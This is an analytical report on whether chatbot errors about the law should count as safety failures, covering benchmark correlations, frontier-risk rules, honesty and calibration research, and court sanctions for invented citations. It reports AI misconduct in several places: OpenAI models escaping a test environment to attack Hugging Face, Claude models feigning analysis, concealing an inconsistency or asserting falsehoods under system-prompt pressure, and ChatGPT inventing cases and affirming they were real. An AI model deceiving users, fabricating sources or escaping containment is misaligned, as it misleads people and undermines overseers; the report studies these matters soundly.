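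The correlation between R-Judge scores and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, depended on the scoring rule. When Ren and colleagues averaged a model's success rates on safe and unsafe records, the correlation was 0.71. When they counted only how often the model recognized safe records as safe, the correlation was 0.16, even though the models' answers were the same. A legal benchmark could be just as sensitive to its scoring rule, so it may be wrong to treat "legal accuracy" as a single thing that either follows capability or doesn't.

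Wang and colleagues also found that small samples can be badly misleading. The correlation was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models, but it fell to 0.16 when they tested more.

Two other studies suggest that greater capability does little to make models behave more safely. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models working as agents choose dangerous actions. It reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and the models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which covers human rights, scored 15 models separately on capability and on avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points worse on avoiding harm.

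*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) compared how accurately 14 models described people, places and other things in Chinese with how well they found false passages in Chinese text. The correlation was 0.83, probably because both tasks draw on the same remembered facts. This fits the claim that factual errors are largely a matter of knowledge, although the study did not test legal questions.

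The calibration results also fit the older study. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error in the settings where its theory predicts good calibration. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a model with only 4 billion parameters could be about as well calibrated as frontier models, the most advanced available. It also found that greater accuracy did not bring better results on hallucination or calibration in several frontier models. The paper describes reducing hallucination as a separate ability from being accurate, which weakens the case for counting every hallucinated statute in the accuracy metric.

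### The limits of attention

Developers also have limited staff to assess risks and limited time to test each model before release. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should focus on flaws that will persist or appear in later models, and "deemphasize issues likely to be resolved through model scaling". If legal accuracy is improving anyway, work on it takes time away from problems that get worse with capability, such as sycophancy.

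Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show how much safety staff may already have to deal with. The company's own models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, described early evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattack capability. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

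*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, but didn't dispute that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Those staff might understandably not want to take on housing law as well.

Incident reports could also become unmanageable. If a chatbot answered a million legal questions a day and got 1% of them seriously wrong, a rule that treated each error as a safety incident would produce 10,000 reports a day. Reviewers could then miss the few reports about attempted cyberattacks.

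But work on legal errors need not take staff away from work on cyberattacks. A housing-law benchmark needs housing lawyers to write it, and they would be little help in reviewing cyberattack risks. A developer can also estimate the number of legal errors from a sample instead of investigating each one. The two kinds of work compete mainly for money and for influence over the release date. Scarcity is therefore a stronger argument against letting legal errors block a release than against including them in a published safety score.

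### Would a false statute count under the frontier-risk rules?

The rules that companies and states have written for the most advanced models cover only very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is about "new risks of severe harm", and its three tracked categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A chatbot that misstates notice periods is a plausible and measurable danger, but bad legal advice isn't novel, and one family's eviction is not severe on this scale.

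OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The severe harms it covers include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. Manipulation is the category closest to errors about the law, because it includes interference in elections. But the framework defines manipulation as "strategic distortion of human behavior". That might cover a propaganda campaign that spread false ballot deadlines, but it would not cover an unintentional error like Grok's in 2024.

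The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, also focuses on catastrophic risks, which it describes as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and AI that can automate or greatly speed up research in fields such as weapons development and AI. A wrong answer about housing law falls far below all of these thresholds.

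California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first US state law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

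- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same words, and its definitions (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026) take effect on 1 January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

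A chatbot that invented a statute would not meet this definition, however many people believed it. Even if wrong answers cost tenants more than $1 billion in total, the losses would come from many separate conversations, and giving bad advice isn't on the list of conduct. The closest item on the list is probably theft, which in both laws includes "theft by false pretense". That might cover an unsupervised debt-collection agent that invented a statute, demanded payment under it and took more than $1 billion in one operation. But a prosecutor of a human debt collector would normally have to prove intent to defraud, and it is unclear how a court would apply that requirement to a model that had simply made a mistake.

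The laws also exclude information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. The old two-month notice rule is still on plenty of websites, so the exclusion would probably cover a chatbot that repeated it, but it wouldn't cover the Residential Notice Act 2021, which appeared only in the chatbot's answer. The difference has no practical effect, since neither error would meet the rest of the definition.

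The duty to report incidents is equally narrow. Under SB 53, "critical safety incidents" include injuries or deaths that follow from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer. They don't include an appeal lost because of a model's factual error. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, gives New York's general deadline as 72 hours.

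All this shows that lawmakers and companies have kept ordinary errors out of their rules for catastrophes, not that they consider such errors irrelevant to safety. Anthropic says in its policy that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and it leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social effects. OpenAI's plan for responding to safety incidents covers more than the incidents the company must report by law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that company frameworks served as a foundation for both state laws, so the similarity between the company and state documents is weak evidence of independent agreement.

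### What the correlations leave open

A high capabilities correlation does not show that legal errors do little harm. Spearman's method uses only the order of the models. If three models, from weakest to strongest, gave wrong deadlines in 40%, 39% and 38% of their answers, the correlation would be 100%, the same as if the rates were 40%, 10% and 0%. Ren and colleagues also look at how steeply scores rise with capability, which helps to tell these cases apart, but neither figure includes the consequences for a person who misses a deadline.

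The correlations don't show that commercial pressure is enough, either. They compare models and contain no information about customers. A developer loses business when customers notice mistakes, as law firms often do, but benefit claimants often miss them. The New York waiter whose boss relied on the city's chatbot wasn't even a customer. Commercial pressure is probably weakest where users can't check the answers, which is roughly where the harm is likely to fall.

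Ren and colleagues' own data give a small reason for caution about relying on product development. Developers make chat models by taking base models, which simply continue a text, and training them further to answer users. RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in the chat models than in the base models. The further training may have made the models more useful, but it seems to have made their confidence less reliable.

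The remaining errors may not disappear. Some have little to do with general ability, since even a very able model has to look up any law that changed after its training. Others may come from sycophancy, which was worse in the more capable models. If a landlord writes, "I'm pretty sure two months is enough, isn't it?", a model that tends to agree with users may say yes even if it would have answered a neutral question correctly.

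*Anchored Confabulation* (2026) describes an error that tends to increase with capability. Giving a model part of the evidence it needs can make it more likely to fill in the rest with a confident falsehood, and the stronger models tested generally did this more. The comparison involved only a few models, and GPT-4o made the error less than its ability would predict, perhaps because of how OpenAI trained it. Still, a tenant who pastes half of a tenancy agreement into a chatbot is giving it this kind of partial evidence. Liu and colleagues also found that false case citations did not fall steadily in the court filings they studied.

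Even if progress eventually removed these errors, people would rely on the models in the meantime, and a better model next year wouldn't help a tenant who has a hearing this Friday.

Another weakness in the argument is that a capability can also be a safety matter. Landing a plane is a skill, and airlines have every commercial reason to want pilots who are good at it, but they still treat a bad landing as a safety failure. The safetywashing study supports the narrower claim that a developer should not present a lower rate of legal errors as a safety achievement if the whole improvement came from a larger model.

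A safety metric could count the errors without giving that credit. Suppose models of a certain general ability usually get 8% of filing deadlines wrong, and a developer releases one of the same ability that gets 5% wrong. The metric could credit the developer with only the three-point difference. The public would still see the full 5% error rate, which is what matters to someone with a deadline.

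Ren and colleagues doubt that such adjustments last. They describe how earlier researchers proposed measures of image-recognition robustness that controlled for general ability, but later work gradually returned to simpler measures that didn't. They prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design, such as RMS calibration error, which a model can't improve just by knowing more law.

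## The case for counting false confidence but not ignorance

Supporters of a middle position in this dispute would count false confidence, but not ignorance, as a safety failure. This position suits a safety metric that a model can't improve just by knowing more law. Suppose two chatbots haven't learned the notice period that applies to a tenant in Leeds. One replies, "I'm not sure of the current rule, so check the government's guidance." The other replies, "Ten weeks, under section 12 of the Residential Notice Act 2021." Supporters would record both chatbots' lack of knowledge in an accuracy metric. They would count only the invented Act as a safety failure, because the chatbot presented something it had no basis for as settled law.

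People already judge professionals this way. A solicitor who doesn't know a notice period offhand can look it up, but one who makes up a statute has committed misconduct. On this view, not knowing a statute is a gap in capability, but inventing one or stating a guess as settled law is a fault of conduct.

Safety researchers have a reason to care about that fault even if they have no interest in housing law. Ignorance of notice periods affects answers about notice periods, but a tendency to cover gaps in knowledge with confident inventions could affect anything a model says, including its report to its developer on whether it ran a test. More knowledge may not fix this tendency, since the safetywashing study found only a weak link between accuracy and calibration error.

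### Honesty and truthfulness

Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set out the underlying distinction in *Truthful AI* (2021). A truthful system avoids stating falsehoods, whereas an honest one states only what it believes. The two come apart when a belief is wrong. For the tenant, whose landlord must give four months' notice, there are four possibilities:

| The model believes | The model says | Honest? | Truthful? |
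|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | Four months | Yes | Yes |
| Two months | Two months | Yes | No |
| Four months | Two months | No | No |
| Two months | Four months | No | Yes |

The second row covers a model that learned the old rule and sincerely repeats it. The third covers a model that knows the new rule but tells tenants "two months" because a letting agency instructed it to. An accuracy metric gives both the same score. The last row is rare, but it shows that a dishonest answer can be right by luck.

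Evans and colleagues proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognized this. They chose this standard over honesty partly because outsiders can't easily inspect what an AI system believes. It covers lies, but also careless guesses that contradict nothing the system believes. The middle position needs this wider standard because a chatbot that states a guess as settled law may not be lying.

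### A benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy

Richard Ren, who led the safetywashing study, also led the work on *The MASK Benchmark* (2025). MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, and it tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. It works roughly like this:

1. Researchers ask the model in neutral wording, more than once, whether a claim is true. If the answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief.
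2. They ask about the same claim in a prompt that gives the model a reason to answer differently, for example by casting it as a company's publicist.
3. They compare the two. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, but a refusal or an evasive answer does not.
4. Separately, they compare the belief with the facts, which gives an accuracy score.

A legal version could instruct a model to discourage disputes on behalf of a letting agency, then have a tenant ask whether a two-month notice with no reason is valid. If the model says the notice is valid, after saying under neutral conditions that it isn't, it has lied. If it says the notice is valid in both conditions, it is honest but wrong.

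The main result was that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. Many leading models lied readily when pressed, including some that scored high on tests of truthfulness. This supports the middle position's premise that ignorance and dishonesty are different faults, and that a developer can reduce one without reducing the other.

MASK tests whether models lie under pressure, so it is less useful for fabricated citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyer wanted real cases and ChatGPT invented some, though nobody had pressed it to deceive the court. A model could do very well on MASK and still invent cases whenever its knowledge ran out, so a metric for legal answers also has to check whether the model's confidence is justified.

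### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose Model C and Model D each answer 100 legal questions and get 80 right. Model C gives every answer a confidence of 95%. Model D gives 60 answers a confidence of 95%, and 57 of them are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 57.5%, and 23 of them are right.

| | Stated confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C, all 100 questions | 95% | 80/100 = 80% | 15 points |
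| Model D, 60 questions | 95% | 57/60 = 95% | 0 |
| Model D, 40 questions | 57.5% | 23/40 = 57.5% | 0 |

Someone who counts errors because they harm people starts with 20 errors for each model, then weights them by severity. Someone who wants a separate accuracy metric reports 80% for both models and leaves accuracy out of the safety score. Only a supporter of the middle position sees a clear difference in the answers themselves, because Model C overstates its reliability by 15 points and Model D doesn't overstate its reliability. Someone who holds the user and the deployed system responsible asks whether the product displayed these percentages and whether anyone acted on them.

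The difference matters to a housing adviser who has time to check only 40 of the answers. With Model D, the adviser checks the 40 uncertain ones and finds 17 of the 20 errors. With Model C, all the answers look equally reliable, so the adviser would have to pick 40 at random and would find about eight.

Model D still gave three wrong answers with 95% confidence. A safety metric that counted every confident error would give a result of 20 for Model C and three for Model D, while one that measured the gap between stated confidence and accuracy would give Model D a perfect score. The gap seems the fairer test of conduct, because Model D's stated confidence already implied that one in twenty of those answers would be wrong.

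A model can also score well on the gap while giving users very little information. Suppose Model E gets 80 of 100 questions right and gives 80% confidence on every answer. Its gap is zero, but the adviser has no idea which answers to check. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.183 for Model C, 0.160 for Model E and 0.126 for Model D. All three are equally accurate, so Model D scores better than Model E only because its confidence separates its stronger answers from its weaker ones. A developer that wanted to measure useful honesty would need to report how well a model does this, as well as its gap.

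### Where Anthropic puts hallucination

Anthropic's system cards from 2026 come close to the middle position. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, puts "Honesty and hallucinations" in the alignment chapter, which covers problems such as deception and hidden goals, and puts the Legal Agent Benchmark, a test of legal work, in the capabilities chapter. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, is arranged the same way. In November the honesty results for the next version were still in the alignment chapter, according to the section numbers in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Earlier, in the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic listed its honesty tests alongside the alignment assessment rather than within it.

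The division isn't perfect, because the honesty sections include a general knowledge test that counts right answers as well as wrong ones. On that test, Opus 5 was more accurate than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but also hallucinated slightly more.

The Opus 5 card gives examples of false confidence. Anthropic used an AI model to summarize about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of Opus 5's training. The clearest worrying pattern was that Opus 5 sometimes gave a final answer more confidently than its private reasoning could support, mostly in mathematics. On a puzzle about folding a cube, the model reasoned that the answer to this kind of problem was commonly B and decided to "go with B". It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent, as if it had worked this out.

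Anthropic's internal monitoring found another case, in which Opus 5 calculated a company's working capital as $3,300 while answering a multiple-choice question. That was not one of the options, so it chose $3,600 and left out a subtotal that would have exposed the mismatch. Anthropic found misleading accounts at least this serious in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. A chatbot that picked a notice period because it sounded right, then added a section number to make the answer look researched, would be doing much the same thing.

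Anthropic's formal test of overconfidence gave a more reassuring result. In the test, a colleague supplies a faulty command for unfamiliar software and asks the model to do something similar. Opus 5 almost always read the documentation before running anything, as a careful model should. Yet people who tried the model before its release complained of overconfident claims, sometimes based on made-up data. Anthropic had another of its models, Mythos 5, review a draft of the chapter. According to that review, the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the chapter and plans to develop new measures of overconfidence. Checking a manual before acting and admitting doubt in conversation seem to be different behaviors, so a legal benchmark should test both.

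On MASK, Opus 5 contradicted its own beliefs slightly more often than two other Claude models, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5, but less often than the other models compared. Mythos 5.1 did worse than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) steered it toward those claims. Anthropic found that the model recognized in its reasoning that the claims were false, but went along with them partly because it judged them "low-harm".

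That judgment may be sensible when the operator wants fiction. It is more worrying when the reader is a customer who has never seen the system prompt, because a model that treats some falsehoods as harmless might treat a small misstatement of a tenant's rights the same way.

Mythos 5.1 did better in Anthropic's automated audit, where AI investigators put models through thousands of simulated situations. It was less likely than earlier models to misdescribe a file's contents or claim it had finished a task when it hadn't. It was therefore more honest on some measures and less honest on another, so a single "honesty score" would depend heavily on which tests the developer included.

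### How much a hedge tells the user

Chatbots seldom give a percentage confidence for an answer about housing law, so users have to judge its reliability from phrases such as "I think" or "this might be". *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much those phrases reveal about reliability. It put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, asking each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about the tribe of "this chief".

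Models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. They hedged 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, so a hedge was some indication of error, and 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong. But 40.2% of unhedged answers were also wrong, so the absence of a hedge is a very poor reason to trust an answer.

Sadi and colleagues summarize this with an AUROC of 0.56. If someone picked one wrong and one right answer at random and guessed that the more heavily hedged one was wrong, they would be correct 56% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing by coin toss would be correct 50% of the time.

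The incomplete questions are especially relevant to law, because people often forget to mention where they live. About a third of the responses (33.7%) were requests for the missing detail or refusals to answer. Among the remaining responses, the error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, but wrong answers were not hedged significantly more often. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions included a stated assumption or a note that something was missing. A tenant who doesn't say whether their flat is in Leeds or Cardiff, for example, needs an answer that begins "If you're in England".

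These figures are only a rough guide to legal advice from the best current models. Just two of the 142 questions were about law. The researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it as low as possible, and told them to be concise, which may have discouraged hedging. The two raters disagreed a good deal at first about how uncertain the wording was, and agreed only after rereading the definitions and scoring it again.

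Anyone measuring false confidence has to decide whether a plain statement counts as a claim to certainty. If it does, about three-quarters of the wrong answers in the study were falsely confident, compared with only 2.1% if the answer must use emphatic words such as "definitely". Counting plain statements makes more sense for legal answers, because a tenant who reads "You have two months" will naturally take it as settled.

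### A sincere error can do just as much harm

A tenant who moves out two months too early pays the same extra rent whether the chatbot made up the notice period or repeated a repealed rule it had learned as current law. If a safety metric should measure harm, counting only the first error seems odd.

The negligence standard narrows this gap considerably. Anthropic says Opus 5's knowledge ends in May 2026. If a user asks that model about notice periods a year later, it has good reason to think the rules may have changed, even if it can't tell how. An unqualified answer would then be overconfident, though sincere. Many answers based on outdated law would therefore count as false confidence, if the model could tell the date and had reason to know that this area of law changes.

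Counting only false confidence would still miss some harmful errors. In *Bowles v. Russell*, the judge's order gave the wrong deadline. A chatbot that relied on that order to tell the prisoner he had seventeen days would have had an excellent source, but the appeal would still have been too late. Perfect calibration doesn't prevent harm either. If Model D answered a million questions with 95% confidence and was right 95% of the time, it would give 50,000 wrong answers without overstating its reliability.

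A chatbot that admits uncertainty can still leave someone with a loss. "I'm not sure, so ask a housing adviser" is good advice for a tenant who can get an appointment, but it is much less useful to one whose hearing is tomorrow morning. And if a chatbot adds the same warning to every answer, users will learn to ignore it.

False confidence is a poor estimate of the total harm from legal errors, but it is a better measure of what developers can reasonably answer for, since a model can admit doubt about a rule it doesn't know. Supporters of the middle position can accept both points if developers also publish the accuracy metric, so that people don't assume a well-calibrated model is usually right about the law.

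### Does a model have beliefs to misreport?

Calling a model dishonest seems to assume that it believes something other than what it says, and researchers disagree about whether language models believe anything. Murray Shanahan argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a basic language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences of text. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann were unconvinced by arguments that models can't have beliefs, but they tested two methods of reading beliefs from a model's internal activity, and both failed in basic ways on new kinds of statement. So even if models have beliefs, researchers may struggle to find them.

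MASK avoids this problem by treating consistent answers to neutral questions as beliefs. A sceptic could reply that the model has produced one text for a neutral prompt and another for a prompt about a publicist, and that there is no special reason to call either one what it "really thinks". If so, "lie" is the wrong word for the mismatch. But the tenant who got the publicist's version would still be worse off, and the test would still have detected the problem.

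Most of the middle position doesn't depend on whether models have beliefs. Model C's 15-point gap is calculated only from the confidence it stated and the answers it got right, so it would be the same if the model had no mind. The cube puzzle can also be judged from the text alone, because the private reasoning contains a guess and the answer describes an analysis that doesn't appear in that reasoning.

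The sceptic does weaken one of the supporters' reasons for treating an invented statute as a safety matter, namely that the same tendency might lead a model to deceive its developer. This is plausible if one disposition towards dishonesty causes both, but less so if overconfidence about law and deception about a failed test are separate habits that need separate training. Mythos 5.1's mixed results suggest that different kinds of dishonesty don't always increase or decrease together, although one model is not much evidence.

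### Is a fabricated citation a lie, a guess or neither?

The citation "Section 12 of the Residential Notice Act 2021" could be a lie, a guess or neither. It would be a lie if the model represented the Act as invented but presented it as real. It would be a guess if the model treated the Act as one uncertain possibility but left out the uncertainty. It would be neither if the model produced words that resembled a legal answer and nothing in its processing tracked whether the Act existed. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater defend something like the last view in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth.

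Work on Opus 5 provides some evidence that fabrications can resemble lies. Anthropic's researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short plain-language descriptions. A recurring theme was "fabrication awareness," in which the model's internal activity represented facts it had invented as fabricated. But the researchers mostly examined an early version of Opus 5, and they chose transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the finding doesn't show how common this is. Representing something as made up also doesn't amount to an intention to deceive, since a model presumably does the same when it writes a short story.

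Other fabrications look more like guesses. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), Ayush Agrawal, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues had models produce academic references, then repeatedly asked them who had written each one. The models tended to name different authors each time for invented references, but were more consistent about real ones. A researcher could likewise ask a model, in several fresh conversations, whether the Residential Notice Act exists and what section 12 covers. If the model consistently said the Act did not exist, its original answer would look like a lie. If its replies varied, the answer was probably a guess. If it described the same non-existent Act every time, it would have something closer to a sincere false belief.

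A score based on false confidence would count the first two results as failures. It would also count the third if the model could feasibly have recognized that its answer was unreliable, for instance by looking up the Act. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. A developer might reduce lies by training a model not to contradict what it represents as true, and reduce guesses by training it to express doubt. A stable false belief needs outside correction. For example, the product could search the official database of legislation before showing the answer, which would catch the invented Act whatever had caused the error.

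## Court sanctions and the case for holding the user responsible

People who hold users and deployed systems responsible generally treat safety as a property of the whole system in use: the model, the product around it, the person who asks, and whatever checks that person makes. For example, an automatic search of the legislation database would protect the tenant in Leeds even if the model kept inventing statutes. In their view, the failure occurs when somebody files an invented case, or acts on it, without looking it up, because a case that is only in a draft hasn't hurt anyone yet.

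A small calculation shows the appeal of this view:

*share of briefs that reach the court with an invented case = share in which the model invents one × share of those that the office fails to catch*

Suppose one law office uses a model that invents a case in 5% of briefs, but someone looks up every citation and misses only one bad brief in fifty. One brief in a thousand then reaches the court with an invented case. A second office uses a better model, which invents a case in only 1% of briefs, but nobody there checks the citations, so one brief in a hundred reaches the court with an invented case. The second office files bad briefs ten times as often, so a safety score based only on the models would rank the two offices in the wrong order.

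Supporters can also say that this approach needs no new rule. Lawyers had a duty to verify their citations long before chatbots existed, and American judges have applied it to AI-generated citations since 2023.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was a kind of super search engine.

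Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes what followed. Schwartz asked ChatGPT to argue the point, then asked it for cases, then for more cases, and "the chatbot complied by making them up". Because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the document under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked at any of the cases it cited.

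Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find most of the cases. The judge couldn't find several of them either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. The lawyers then filed excerpts of the invented opinions. One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into a complaint by another man who couldn't board an overbooked flight. The judge called its legal analysis "gibberish". Schwartz had already searched for the full text of *Varghese* without finding it. When he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, the reply was yes.

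Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He based the penalty on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which anyone who signs a court filing certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule also covers people who represent themselves. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but he faulted the lawyers for abandoning their job as gatekeepers.

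Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, without a request from Avianca, so he had to find bad faith to justify the penalty. The invented cases alone were not enough. He found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by signing without making any inquiry and by telling a false story about a holiday to get more time. In Schwartz's case, he based the finding mainly on the failure to admit that *Varghese* was missing. Castel wrote that sloppy research alone would have been unreasonable but not bad faith, and that "the record now would look quite different" if the lawyers had come clean soon after Avianca's reply.

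So the best-known penalty for an AI error punished human conduct, much of it weeks after the error. This fits the argument for user responsibility well. But the ruling also lists blameless people who were or could be harmed, such as the opponent who pays to expose the fakes and the client who loses the chance to argue from real cases. Invented cases are also easy to spread by accident. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm at the sanctions stage included three of them in their own brief's table of authorities and had to file a correction.

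### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches in Paris, began collecting such decisions in April 2025. His collection had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin includes a decision in *AI Hallucination Cases* if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds, or implies, that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is usually not enough. An entry need not involve a punishment. Among the entries for the second half of January 2026, the most common outcome was a warning. One warning went to a litigant in Kansas even though the court had not established whether the brief contained any hallucinations. Charlotin's own software then found at least two.

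The database omits fake citations that nobody connected with AI and any that judges and opponents missed. Its coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to get. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list that includes suspected cases, which reached 100 in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded Charlotin's list on 12 October 2026 and counted the American decisions that involved lawyers:

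| Year | US decisions involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 |

With one undated entry, these figures add up to the company's total of 587. Vaquill's count for the end of 2025, 225, is also fairly close to one cited by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In February 2026, the court cited Charlotin as having found 239 American cases of hallucination by lawyers.

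The jump between 2024 and 2025 is harder to interpret. Charlotin had to find the earlier decisions in retrospect, so he may have missed more of them. Lawyers were also using AI more, and judges and opponents had learned to look for its mistakes. Each of these could have contributed to the jump without the models becoming less reliable.

Suppose that in one year lawyers file 100,000 briefs written with AI, that 1% contain an invented case, and that courts notice a tenth of those. The database gains 100 entries. The next year lawyers file 500,000 such briefs, only 0.5% contain an invented case, and courts notice a fifth of them. The database gains 500. The count has gone up fivefold while the software has become twice as reliable. Court decisions can prove that these errors reach judges and that people get into trouble for them, but they can't give a model's error rate. For that, researchers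 have to test the models under controlled conditions, as in Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." He may be right about courts, where an opponent has a strong reason to check each citation. But the database can't show losses outside court, such as unclaimed benefits.

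### Who files invented law

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford used an October 2025 copy of the database to find out which American lawyers were involved. Pfefferkorn identified 129 law firms and public bodies in 114 cases. Half of them (65) were lawyers practising alone and another 51 were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, together making up 90% of the total. Only two firms had more than a thousand lawyers.

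The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 64 cases and the defendant in 35. Court records named the AI tool in only 34 cases, and 18 of those involved some version of ChatGPT. Six involved tools from Westlaw, one of the main commercial databases of American law.

The 90% figure does not by itself show that lawyers in small and solo practices are more careless. Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by such practices, so their lawyers would make up much of the list even if they were as careful as anyone else. Their mistakes may also be more likely to reach a court, since a large firm has more people who might catch an error before filing. This second explanation fits the idea that safety is a property of the whole system, because the same ChatGPT answer is more dangerous in an office where one overworked person does the research, writes the brief and files it.

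Pfefferkorn left out another 160 American cases because the person responsible had no lawyer. Self-represented litigants were still the majority a year later, accounting for 885 of the 1,492 American entries (59%) in Vaquill's count.

Courts treat people who file AI errors without a lawyer quite differently from case to case. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 New York cases involving AI errors in a year. Six involved people without lawyers, none of whom faced a large fine. Mealey's *Pro Se AI Briefing Errors Met With Varying Outcomes* (2026) describes three state appeal courts whose responses ranged from a warning to thousands of dollars in fees and the dismissal of a case. In August 2026, a California court ordered a married couple who had represented themselves to pay their opponents' legal fees for the appeal, according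 to California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026).

### A specialist tool in a criminal appeal

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) gives a reason for caution about responding to *Mata* by having lawyers replace general chatbots with products designed for legal work. John Farris had pleaded guilty in Kentucky, and the trial judge gave him a two-level increase under the federal sentencing guidelines for a leading role in drug trafficking. He appealed the increase, and because he couldn't afford a lawyer, the court appointed one at public expense.

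The judges became suspicious when they saw that the main brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is Westlaw's AI product. They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources. The brief also misdescribed two real cases. It said that the Sixth Circuit had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. It cited *United States v. Anthony* as a case in which the defendant had not supervised anyone, but he had conceded that he was a supervisor. The court had ruled in his favour because of how the sentencing judge counted participants.

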